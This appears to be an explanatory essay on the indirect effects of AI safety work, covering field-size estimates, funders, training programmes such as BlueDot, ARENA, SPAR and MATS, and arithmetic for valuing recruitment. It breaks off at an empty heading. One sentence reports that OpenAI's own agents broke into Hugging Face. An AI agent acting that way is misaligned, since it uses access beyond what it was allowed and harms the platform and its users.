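# Indirect effects of AI safety work: training, recruitment and the risk of captured regulation

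## What are the indirect effects of AI safety work?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Part of the work is technical. Researchers study how models arrive at their outputs, test models for dangerous abilities and look for training methods that keep them under human control. The rest is policy research, advocacy and lawmaking. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, counts both parts as AI safety if they aim to reduce catastrophic risk.

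Most AI safety work is direct work, meaning research, engineering or policy work intended to reduce AI risk through its own results. It also has indirect effects, which come through people, institutions or rules. For example, a paper might describe a way to catch a language model giving deceptive answers. The paper has a direct effect if the method works and a developer adopts it. It can have indirect effects even if the method later turns out not to work. A junior author who learned to run large experiments while writing it may use that skill for thirty years, at a safety institute or at a company racing to build stronger models. A student may read it and leave physics for AI safety. A legislator may cite it in support of a bill, which may become a good law or one that mainly keeps small firms out of the market.

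The effects of AI safety work are sometimes almost entirely indirect. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. But 80,000 Hours credits the bill with setting off a wide public debate, and thinks it introduced many policymakers to the main questions of AI governance.

Some people pursue indirect effects on purpose through field-building, which some funders call capacity-building. It means recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety. Its supporters argue that one person can achieve more by bringing in several others than by doing research alone. That depends heavily on what those others would have done anyway.

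### The channels

AI safety work has indirect effects through at least six routes: skills, recruitment, staff moving to companies, ideas and reputation, staff and advice reaching government, and rules. Each can do good or harm.

People who do safety research learn to train, probe and evaluate large models. They also pass these skills on; an academic who spends most of her time on research may still teach dozens of students. This increases the number of people able to do difficult safety work. But the same skills are valuable to AI firms, which can pay employees millions of dollars to speed up AI progress, as 80,000 Hours points out. Safety organisations cannot match that pay.

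How much the field gains from a new recruit depends on who would have done the job otherwise. If someone nearly as good would have filled the post, most of the gain disappears, a loss known as displacement. Recruiting can also backfire. 80,000 Hours notes that recruits may leave work in which they would have done more good, do the new work badly, or alienate possible allies, and that a poor first impression may put off capable people. It judges these outcomes much rarer than the good ones, but concedes that it is hard to survey people who never joined. This is a serious limitation, because the evidence leaves out people driven away by a clumsy introduction.

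Some recruits go to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There they can build safety methods into systems that millions of people use and argue for caution before a release. They can also cause capability spillover, which happens when work or people meant to make AI systems safer speed up progress in what those systems can do. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, adds that safety researchers may make other people more inclined to do capabilities research, and so intensify the race between developers.

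AI safety work can also have indirect effects through ideas and reputation, without anyone changing jobs. Hundreds of academics and politicians have voiced concern about catastrophic risk from AI, which gives the subject a credibility it lacked ten years ago. But the idea that AI will be immensely powerful also makes building it more attractive. The same Forum discussion quotes Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, relaying a claim by the writer and researcher Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of early worry about AI risk was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to accelerate AI progress. Berger neither vouched for the claim nor conceded that such an effect would clearly be bad. The discussion also raises the concern that researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and their employers, so decision-makers who listen to them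 may feel safer than they should.

There is some evidence of the advertising effect among investors, but it is thin. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), S&P analyst Naveen Sarma answers "No" when asked whether AI investors care about an AI apocalypse. Axios adds that existential risk, if anything, favours the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. A few analysts' remarks can show that talk of doom does not frighten investors, but not that it has affected how much they invest.

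AI safety work also supplies governments with staff and advice. Policy fellowships place people in legislatures and agencies, and research groups write for officials who would otherwise get much of their technical knowledge from AI companies. 80,000 Hours links the founding of the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the attention drawn by safety concerns. The danger is that a small network with few donors and similar opinions gains more influence than its arguments merit. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further and called public distrust of AI manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. She has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums, and traces more than $1 billion to a handful of donors.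 Grant records confirm that the money is concentrated, but they don't show whether the groups created the distrust or merely shared it.

Rules are where public and company interests meet most directly. Licensing prohibits an activity without prior permission from a designated body. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry's influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Requiring a licence to train very large models might stop a reckless developer, but it might also protect an established firm from a new competitor that cannot afford the compliance staff. The good intentions of the rule's supporters do not determine which of these happens, and economists have several competing theories about what does.

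In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe helps the AI industry when regulation threatens. He recalls a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives facing damaging science decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings. AI companies, he argues, have found another defence, which is to flood the debate with potential future risks. The usual worry about licensing is nearly the opposite, that talk of catastrophe helps bring in regulation that suits the industry. Both could be true of different companies or bills, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

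### How many people work on AI safety

80,000 Hours says the AI safety field grew by 3,000 per cent, from "only a few dozen" full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The later figure comes from McAleese (2025), *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. It estimates about 400 in 2022, including 300 in technical work, and about 1,100 in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work.

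McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. His technical list has 70 organisations and 645 people, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025. His non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 people. Some of the largest entries are public bodies. He estimates that the AI Security Institute has 50 technical staff and another 25 in governance, and that the European AI Office has 50. Among frontier developers, he lists 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data gives annual growth of 24 per cent in organisations and 21 per cent in staff.

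A reader objected, and McAleese agreed, that the count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out academics who work on the same problems without using the label, and the same reader suspected large gaps in China. It also omits RAND, a large American policy research institute, as well as BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, which work to enlarge the field. Other errors inflate the count. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged there, and Apart Research appears twice. The critics expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right.

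BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's total were the whole field, BlueDot's former students would make up almost all of it, which is implausible. Some of the gap comes from a year or so of growth since McAleese's count. The rest must come from a broader definition of an AI safety role, and figures for a programme's success depend on that definition as much as figures for the field's size do.

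Earlier counts were no more certain. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from January 2023, also estimated about 400 people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It counted about 800 more in complementary roles, a figure its authors called highly uncertain.

The field's rate of growth is less certain than its size. The "few dozen" of 2017 and the thousand of 2025 come from different people counting in different ways. McAleese's curve uses each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Adding up his entries for organisations that existed by 2017 gives about 220 people in that year, which would mean the field grew about fivefold by 2025 instead of thirtyfold. Fivefold is surely too low, because most of those organisations began much smaller, but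 the gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on the 3,000 per cent figure.

It is also unclear how much of the growth field-builders caused. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-builder, attributes some of it to the rise of large language models and much of the rest to deliberate recruiting and training. It also notes that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff, so the field may be shrinking relative to the industry it tries to make safe.

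### The organisations and their money

Field-building has a small set of recurring types of organisation:

- Course providers, such as BlueDot Impact with its team of seven, teach newcomers the main problems and arguments.
- Research fellowships, such as MATS for technical work and GovAI for policy, give early-career people training and contacts in the field.
- Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, bring in undergraduates and can fall apart quickly without good organisers.
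- Shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, put people from different organisations in the same building.
- Career advisers, chiefly 80,000 Hours, help graduates and experienced professionals find roles.
- Funders pay for nearly all of the above.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in the whole previous year. Its capacity-building team, which now works mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The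 organisation's total giving in 2025, across all causes including global health, was over $1 billion, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Berger also says that the organisation "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 on.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, compares the main funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears in more than one row of the full list.

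| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of the field's funding in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one donor, but part of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put at $37.8 billion if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation.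 (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder.) The older money also has ties to the industry. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. The couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest.

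Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly the market values them. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving and that OpenAI brought in after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This example only partly supports her case, because Redwood's current funding comes mostly from a fortune that began with Facebook. Her concern applies better to future funding, because Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings.

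## What do training programmes teach, and where do their graduates go?

People come into AI safety by many routes, but the main training programmes form a rough sequence. A newcomer might start with BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online reading course, and then learn to build and probe models at ARENA, an engineering bootcamp in London. They can get a first try at research through SPAR, which pairs beginners with working researchers for part-time projects. The last step before a job is often MATS, a full-time research fellowship. BlueDot names ARENA, SPAR and MATS among the places its graduates go next.

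| Programme | Time | Getting in | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Technical AI Safety | 30 hours online, over six days or six weeks | Application; some knowledge of how language models learn | Free |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Five weeks full-time in London | Coding test and interview; offers to about 6% of applicants | Travel and housing, no stipend |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 5–20 hours a week for three months, remote | Mentors choose; no research experience needed | No stipend |
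| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks full-time, mainly in Berkeley or London | Several rounds; offers to 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and computing |

People do not have to take these steps in order. MATS does not require previous experience in AI safety, and eight participants in ARENA's summer 2026 course came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

### Reading, coding and a first project

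Each unit of BlueDot Impact's course has two to three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video discussion among about eight people, led by someone who works in the field. The units cover the main technical approaches, including interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), evaluations of what a model can do, and control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its overseers). In thirty hours, participants can learn what these approaches are meant to do and perhaps choose between them, but not become good at any. BlueDot recommends a more general 25-hour course beforehand and a 30-hour project with a mentor afterwards.

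As well as teaching, BlueDot looks out for promising participants, introduces them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships, and makes small grants to those who want to build something. So participants can get contacts and money at the first step, before they have much technical skill.

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It claims to have trained more than 10,000 people, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500, but it counts only hundreds now working on making AI go well. The 25 per cent must therefore cover only some graduates or include many jobs outside that work.

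Participants in ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) learn by writing code in pairs. The first week, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks. In the second week, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and try to work out what its parts are doing. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth covers designing evaluations. In the fifth, participants do their own projects and plan their next career steps.

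ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The larger figure fits better, because eight people could not come and 27 started. One left partway through. ARENA favours applicants who seem likely to go into safety rather than general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both.

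ARENA measured learning by asking the 26 people who finished to rate themselves out of ten at the beginning and the end. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. The gains are large, but they measure confidence, and participants reported them on the last day of a course they scored 8.8 for enjoyment. Some also thought they had underrated themselves at the start. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and an exam at the end would be better evidence of skill than another questionnaire.

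Participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. Taken literally, ARENA saves each of them about a month. One participant thought the speed was beside the point and that the course had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many others would also never have learned the material on their own, a month is far too low an estimate of the benefit. The survey cannot settle this, because people are poor judges of what they would have done without the course.

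At the end of ARENA's course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. According to the report, all six had their offers before the course began, so the 23 per cent is not a placement rate. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those openings came directly from spending five weeks in LISA, the shared office where ARENA takes place. Those two openings are better evidence of the programme's effect than the six confirmed jobs, though they may not lead to jobs.

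SPAR is closer to real research. It takes undergraduates, postgraduates and professionals, and its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects under mentors from universities, AI companies and safety organisations. Participants help a mentor with a project and learn how to choose a question, run the work and write it up. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, the three months end with a Demo Day, which AI safety organisations attend. Participants can keep a job or a degree going, so they give up fairly little to find out that research doesn't suit them. SPAR lists papers at major machine-learning conferences and jobs in AI safety among its past participants' achievements, but the list doesn't show what share of participants achieved either.

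People who want to work on policy follow a similar path with less programming. BlueDot runs a 25-hour course on governing advanced AI. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two research organisations, then offer fellowships of about three months in which people study a policy question under a supervisor. MATS also has policy tracks, for which it looks for people who write well, know how government works and understand the technology well enough to engage with it. Places are scarce. In summer 2026, 445 people applied to the Policy and Strategy track, and 17 of them received an offer from MATS.

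### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS, whose name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, began in late 2021. In winter 2023–24 it had 63 fellows and about 20 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In autumn 2026 MATS ran a third cohort in the same year for the first time, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

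Mentors used to do most of the selection at MATS. The programme divides its fellows into streams, each pursuing the research agenda of one mentor or a group of mentors, and each stream reviewed its own applicants. This became a lot of reading as the number of applications grew. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026.

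For that tenth cohort, MATS added a central review before the mentors made their selections. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Research experience counted for less if it was far from the work the applicant wanted to do. Applicants who scored well could then apply to particular streams, whose mentors used work tests and interviews before ranking the applicants they wanted.

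MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 applicants through this process. Of these, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the mentors' stage. Mentors ranked 189. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports how well the score identifies the applicants mentors want. On the empirical track, if one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not are picked at random, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82 per cent of the time. Using the score as a filter raises that figure considerably, because people with low scores never reached the mentors. Among those who did, the figure falls to 68 per cent, where chance would give 50.

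Predicting who will do good research is harder still. MATS (2026) reviewed five cohorts and found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The whole application form accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34 per cent in the eighth and 26 per cent in the ninth. Only people who got in have ratings, so these relationships look weaker than they are among all applicants. Even so, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calls fine ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork", so MATS turns away some people who would have done as well as those it takes.

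The quality of fellows has not visibly fallen so far as the programme has grown. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from the sixth cohort to the ninth. This is only weak evidence, because mentors may grade fellows against one another, and the review was written before the much larger tenth cohort was rated.

### What fellows do and produce

Fellows first settle on a project. In the largest group of streams, Anthropic holds a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences, and from the second week they work with whoever proposed the project. Other mentors assign a topic or work one out with the fellow. A project might aim to detect deception in a model, or to explain why a model did something alarming.

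Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They also have a research manager, a member of MATS staff who tracks the project, helps when it stalls and assists with grant applications. The two milestones are a research plan partway through and a presentation at the end.

MATS reports that about 75 per cent of fellows continue after the first twelve weeks into a more independent extension of six to twelve months, and that the extension makes up about 60 per cent of all the time fellows spend in the programme. A MATS graduate has often done most of a year of paid research, which should have larger effects than a summer school.

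MATS has also increased its funding for fellows. In summer 2026 it offered each one a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For winter 2027 it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, for technical fellows, up to $16,000 a month for computing. A technical fellow who used the full allowance would receive about $60,000 over the twelve weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel. Few beginners could pay for that much computing themselves, and some experiments on large models require it.

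The most visible product is papers. By its own count, MATS has more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* breaks publications down by fellow. Its rows for the fifth to eighth cohorts add up to 203 of 295 fellows (69 per cent) with at least one paper. In the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 had published, but they had had only about six months to do so. Paper counts also include work that good researchers might have produced elsewhere.

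### Where the graduates work

MATS says that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 graduates work in AI safety or security. A year earlier it gave the figure as 80 per cent and counted more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND and Redwood Research. Jobs at the AI companies on that list carry the risk of capability spillover. MATS does not explain how it calculated either percentage, so the figures might include fellows on extensions that MATS itself pays for.

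The alumni surveys have a clearer design, and their weaknesses are easier to see. MATS's analysis of its early cohorts, now mainly of historical interest, had 72 respondents, 46 per cent of those asked. Of these, 78 per cent (about 56 people) were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. About 157 people were asked, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if they all did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, but response rates matter a great deal when people with good news are the most likely to reply.

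In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 replies. It had supported more than 450 people by then, so at most about 27 per cent answered. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort. Across all the cohorts combined, about 64 per cent of these respondents had published something since MATS, a third had a paper at a leading conference, and 46 per cent had received further funding.

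The employment answers are hard to use. By the same arithmetic, about 95 per cent worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a frontier AI company. Hardly anybody has two full-time jobs, so the categories must overlap heavily, and the survey report names no individual employers that might help separate them. Its commentary puts the share at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+", which doesn't match its own table. Another difficulty is that nearly a third of the 106 belonged to the eighth cohort, which ran in summer 2025, so they had only just finished the programme or were still in an extension.

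Publication rates offer a rough check on whether the survey respondents were typical. Among alumni of the fifth to seventh cohorts, 78 per cent of respondents reported a paper, while MATS's later tracking found one for 73 per cent of all the fellows it followed from those cohorts. The tracked fellows had more time to publish, which hides part of the difference, but respondents still do not look much more productive than the rest. They may be less typical in where they worked, since people who have left the field have less reason to answer the survey.

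### Skill, contacts and credentials

MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). The report concludes that contacts and validation matter most and that people name skill less often. That holds if the CV, contacts and references are added together, for 75 mentions, but no single one of them was mentioned more often than skill. Some people may also have given more than one of these three answers.

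These gains differ in their value to the field. Someone who becomes better at research can do work she could not have done before. A reference from a well-known mentor may only move her ahead of another applicant for the same job, and displacing that applicant may cancel most of the gain. References still have some social value, because they help employers avoid bad hires. Contacts fall somewhere in between, since an introduction may start a collaboration that would not otherwise have existed, or may only affect who hears about a vacancy.

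Mentors seem to supply much of the skill and the credentials. MATS found that 61 per cent of fellows in an earlier cohort attributed at least half the value of the programme to their mentor. This reliance on mentors limits how easily such programmes can expand, since working with fellows usually takes time from mentors' own research.

Money matters much more to some people than to others. When MATS once asked alumni what stipend they would have needed, 35 per cent said they would have come without one. The survey left out people who couldn't afford to come, and alumni answered knowing how the fellowship had turned out for them.

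Confidence is the least tangible of the gains. ARENA's participants went from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten in their belief that technical AI safety was the right career for them. That increase could persuade someone who would be good at the work to leave a secure job, but it could also keep someone of middling ability applying for years to fellowships that reject more than nine in ten applicants.

### Would they have got there anyway?

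MATS lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, first among the organisations its alumni co-founded. Apollo has in turn provided training and jobs for others entering the field. Its researchers have mentored for SPAR and MATS, and its head, Marius Hobbhahn, gave careers advice to ARENA's summer 2026 participants. ARENA counts engineers at Apollo among its graduates.

How much credit MATS deserves for this depends on what Apollo's founders would have done without it. If MATS gave them the idea, the colleagues or the confidence to start, Apollo alone might be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. If they would have founded it a few months later anyway, MATS only sped it up by those months. Apollo's place on a list of alumni companies is consistent with either possibility. This matters for the whole programme because MATS says that about 10 per cent of its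 alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and a few of these start-ups may account for much of its total effect.

There is some evidence on what fellows would have done without MATS, but it is self-reported. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, 24 per cent expected that they would otherwise have been doing alignment research on their own, 13 per cent that they would have been doing it with a mentor, and 21 per cent that they would have been at a technology company outside alignment. For the first two groups, MATS mainly offered better conditions for work they had already chosen. It could have changed the careers of the third group, unless they would have entered the field a year later anyway.

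A comparison group would be much better than guesses of this kind, and MATS already has a natural one. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants they wanted, but only 126 got an offer. Since applications predict performance so poorly, the 63 on the waiting list were probably not far behind the last people to get in. In two years, MATS could ask both groups where they work and what they have published. With one cohort, the comparison would reliably detect only a large effect, perhaps a gap of twenty percentage points in the share working on AI safety, so it would make sense to combine several cohorts.

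Nobody seems to have made such a comparison of accepted and narrowly rejected applicants for any of these programmes. The main findings of MATS's 31 analyses cover who gets in, how mentors rate fellows and what fellows publish, but not what became of the people it turned away. MATS sensibly recommends reading its alumni survey as an upper bound on its effect, but the true effect could be nearly that large or close to zero.

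Some of the people MATS rejects apply again. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of newcomers. The returning applicants may have improved since without MATS, or only the stronger ones may have tried again. MATS did not record which cohort they had applied to before or how close they had come to being accepted. If many of them improved on their own, part of the fellowship's effect is to bring forward AI safety careers that would have begun anyway.

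## Is recruiting others worth more than doing the work oneself?

An AI safety researcher could spend the next few weeks on her own project or on persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of his career. If he agrees, the field loses a few weeks of her research and gains the rest of his career. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, uses a similar example to explain what she calls the multiplier effect. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds most of the programmes her argument favours. She concludes that many people now joining Apollo, Redwood, RAND or Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start field-building organisations, and would do more good that way.

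The argument depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how far anyone can deliberately change other people's careers. Bergal offers evidence mainly for the second premise and relies on her own judgement for the first. In 2021 she split her time between technical grants and field-building grants. She later moved entirely to field-building because she thought that team was several times more effective, perhaps ten times. She adds that technical grants look considerably better now than they did then.

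When a researcher leaves for field-building, less research may be lost than it seems, because displacement applies to her own job too. If she turns down a post with hundreds of applicants, someone else will do much of what she would have done. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of people, but that the best candidate is often well ahead of the second-best. The move therefore loses little research if she is an average hire, but may lose a lot if she is exceptional. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that people able to lead a field-building organisation should strongly consider doing so, but that he didn't know how many could.

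### What people say influenced them

In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so, and asked them to name the four things that had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent and conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, at 12 per cent.

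These answers show that field-building programmes feature prominently in how people explain their careers, but they are weaker evidence that the programmes caused those careers. The funder ran the survey and found some respondents through organisations that do field-building, so it probably reached too many people who liked them. Bergal acknowledges both problems and warns that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. The survey also covered only people who had entered the field or were on their way into it. A student group that inspired one in two members would therefore look the same as a group that inspired one in fifty, if each produced the same number of researchers.

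In 2020 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had run a similar survey. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes 217 respondents, whom the funder invited because it expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good. Open Philanthropy estimates that they typically spent about three hours on the survey, and says that leaders of some of the organisations being assessed advised on its design.

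The 2020 survey also shows how much the answers depend on the question. Respondents first named their main influences freely, and later rated 34 influences from a list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the list question, but 13th or 15th on the open one. Open Philanthropy suggests mostly ignoring its high ranking, since respondents knew it would read their answers. The 60 per cent figure from 2023 comes from an open question, which is the better kind, though those respondents also knew who was asking.

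Rose reports that, by one measure, about 40 per cent of the credit went to organisations and 30 per cent to people respondents had met, with most of the rest going to books, blogs and groups. Much recruiting therefore seems to happen in conversation. Adam Kaufman, now a researcher at Redwood, told Bergal that he probably owes his job to a talk with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. Shlegeris could have that talk without giving up running a laboratory. For many researchers, the realistic choice is whether to spend a few days a year on recruiting, which is a much smaller sacrifice than changing careers.

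### Counting the careers gained

The number of careers a programme adds to the field depends on four quantities:

Careers gained = participants × (share entering the field with the programme − share entering without it) × (1 − displacement)

Suppose 100 people take a course and 40 of them later work on AI safety. If 30 of the 100 would have entered the field anyway, the course brought in ten, although the organisers might reasonably report 40 recruits. If displacement cancels half of those ten, the field gains the equivalent of five careers.

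The organisers can count the first 40 by looking up their graduates. The other two numbers are much harder to find, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Share entering with the course | Share entering without it | Displacement | Careers gained per 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 15 |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 5 |
| 40% | 38% | 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 30% | 90% | 1 |

All four courses could truthfully advertise that 40 per cent of their graduates work in AI safety, so a placement rate alone is weak evidence of a course's effect. A selective programme may have a high rate mainly because it admits people who were already heading into the field.

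The formula leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but do so sooner. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, regards this acceleration as a large part of what his programme achieves. Counting years of work instead of careers would include it. In the first example, suppose the other 30 people also each enter the field six months earlier because of the course. After the same discount for displacement, that is worth 7.5 years of work. The five extra careers are worth 100 years if each lasts twenty, so acceleration adds little. But if only the next five years of AI safety work count, because powerful AI arrives soon, the extra careers are worth 25 years and acceleration is a substantial part of the total.

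The value of recruiting also depends on what recruits would have done outside AI safety. In the comments on Bergal's article, one reader asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety, and said that dozens of acquaintances felt pressure to do so. Someone connected with Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both points can be right, but a full account would subtract the good that each recruit would have done elsewhere, which is greater for a public health doctor than for a hedge fund trader.

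### The estimate for BlueDot Impact

The best-known application of the multiplier argument is the 80,000 Hours estimate for BlueDot Impact. BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that if BlueDot's courses made each person in those roles about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, its team of seven was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

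In the formula's terms, about 14 per cent of participants entered the field, and about 13 per cent would have done so anyway. 80,000 Hours assumes this gap of little more than one percentage point and gives no measurement to support it. It lists some complications, such as graduates who will find roles later, graduates who will leave the field and the work of course leaders outside the staff, but still thinks 100 careers is a reasonable approximation. It does not list displacement, which would reduce the 100 careers to 50 if it were one half.

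The starting figure of nearly 1,000 also looks too high, since it would be almost the whole field by the 2025 count. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from an old job advertisement in which BlueDot Impact said it had trained about 5,000 people in technical AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity, and that around 1,000 of them worked in "high-impact jobs". That category is wider than full-time AI safety roles and presumably includes some people who work on pandemics. This qualification may have been dropped before the figure reached 80,000 Hours.

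Later, after training over 7,000 people, BlueDot Impact wrote that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Even that is hard to reconcile with the 2025 count of about 145 people working on safety at the three combined. The count was probably too low, but some of these graduates must do work other than safety, particularly at the two companies. If the true number of graduates working in AI safety is nearer 500 than 1,000, the estimate falls to 50 careers before accounting for displacement and 25 after.

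Even at 25 careers, BlueDot still comes out well ahead of its seven staff, who could have contributed at most seven careers by doing direct work and have so far given BlueDot only a few years each. Recruiting would be worth less than direct work here only if the courses made people less than about 3 per cent more likely to enter the field, even with only 500 graduates in it and half their value lost to displacement. That is possible, since only five of Bergal's 329 respondents in the 2023 survey named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a forerunner of BlueDot's present courses, among their top four influences, though it was then fairly new. The comparison with seven people will also become less favourable, because BlueDot Impact's *About us* now lists a team of 20 and $71 million raised.

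A cheap course that reaches thousands of people probably adds more to the field than its staff would by taking research jobs, because it needs only a very small effect on each participant to do so. This argument is much weaker for a small, expensive programme for people already committed to AI safety.

### Several programmes can claim the same person

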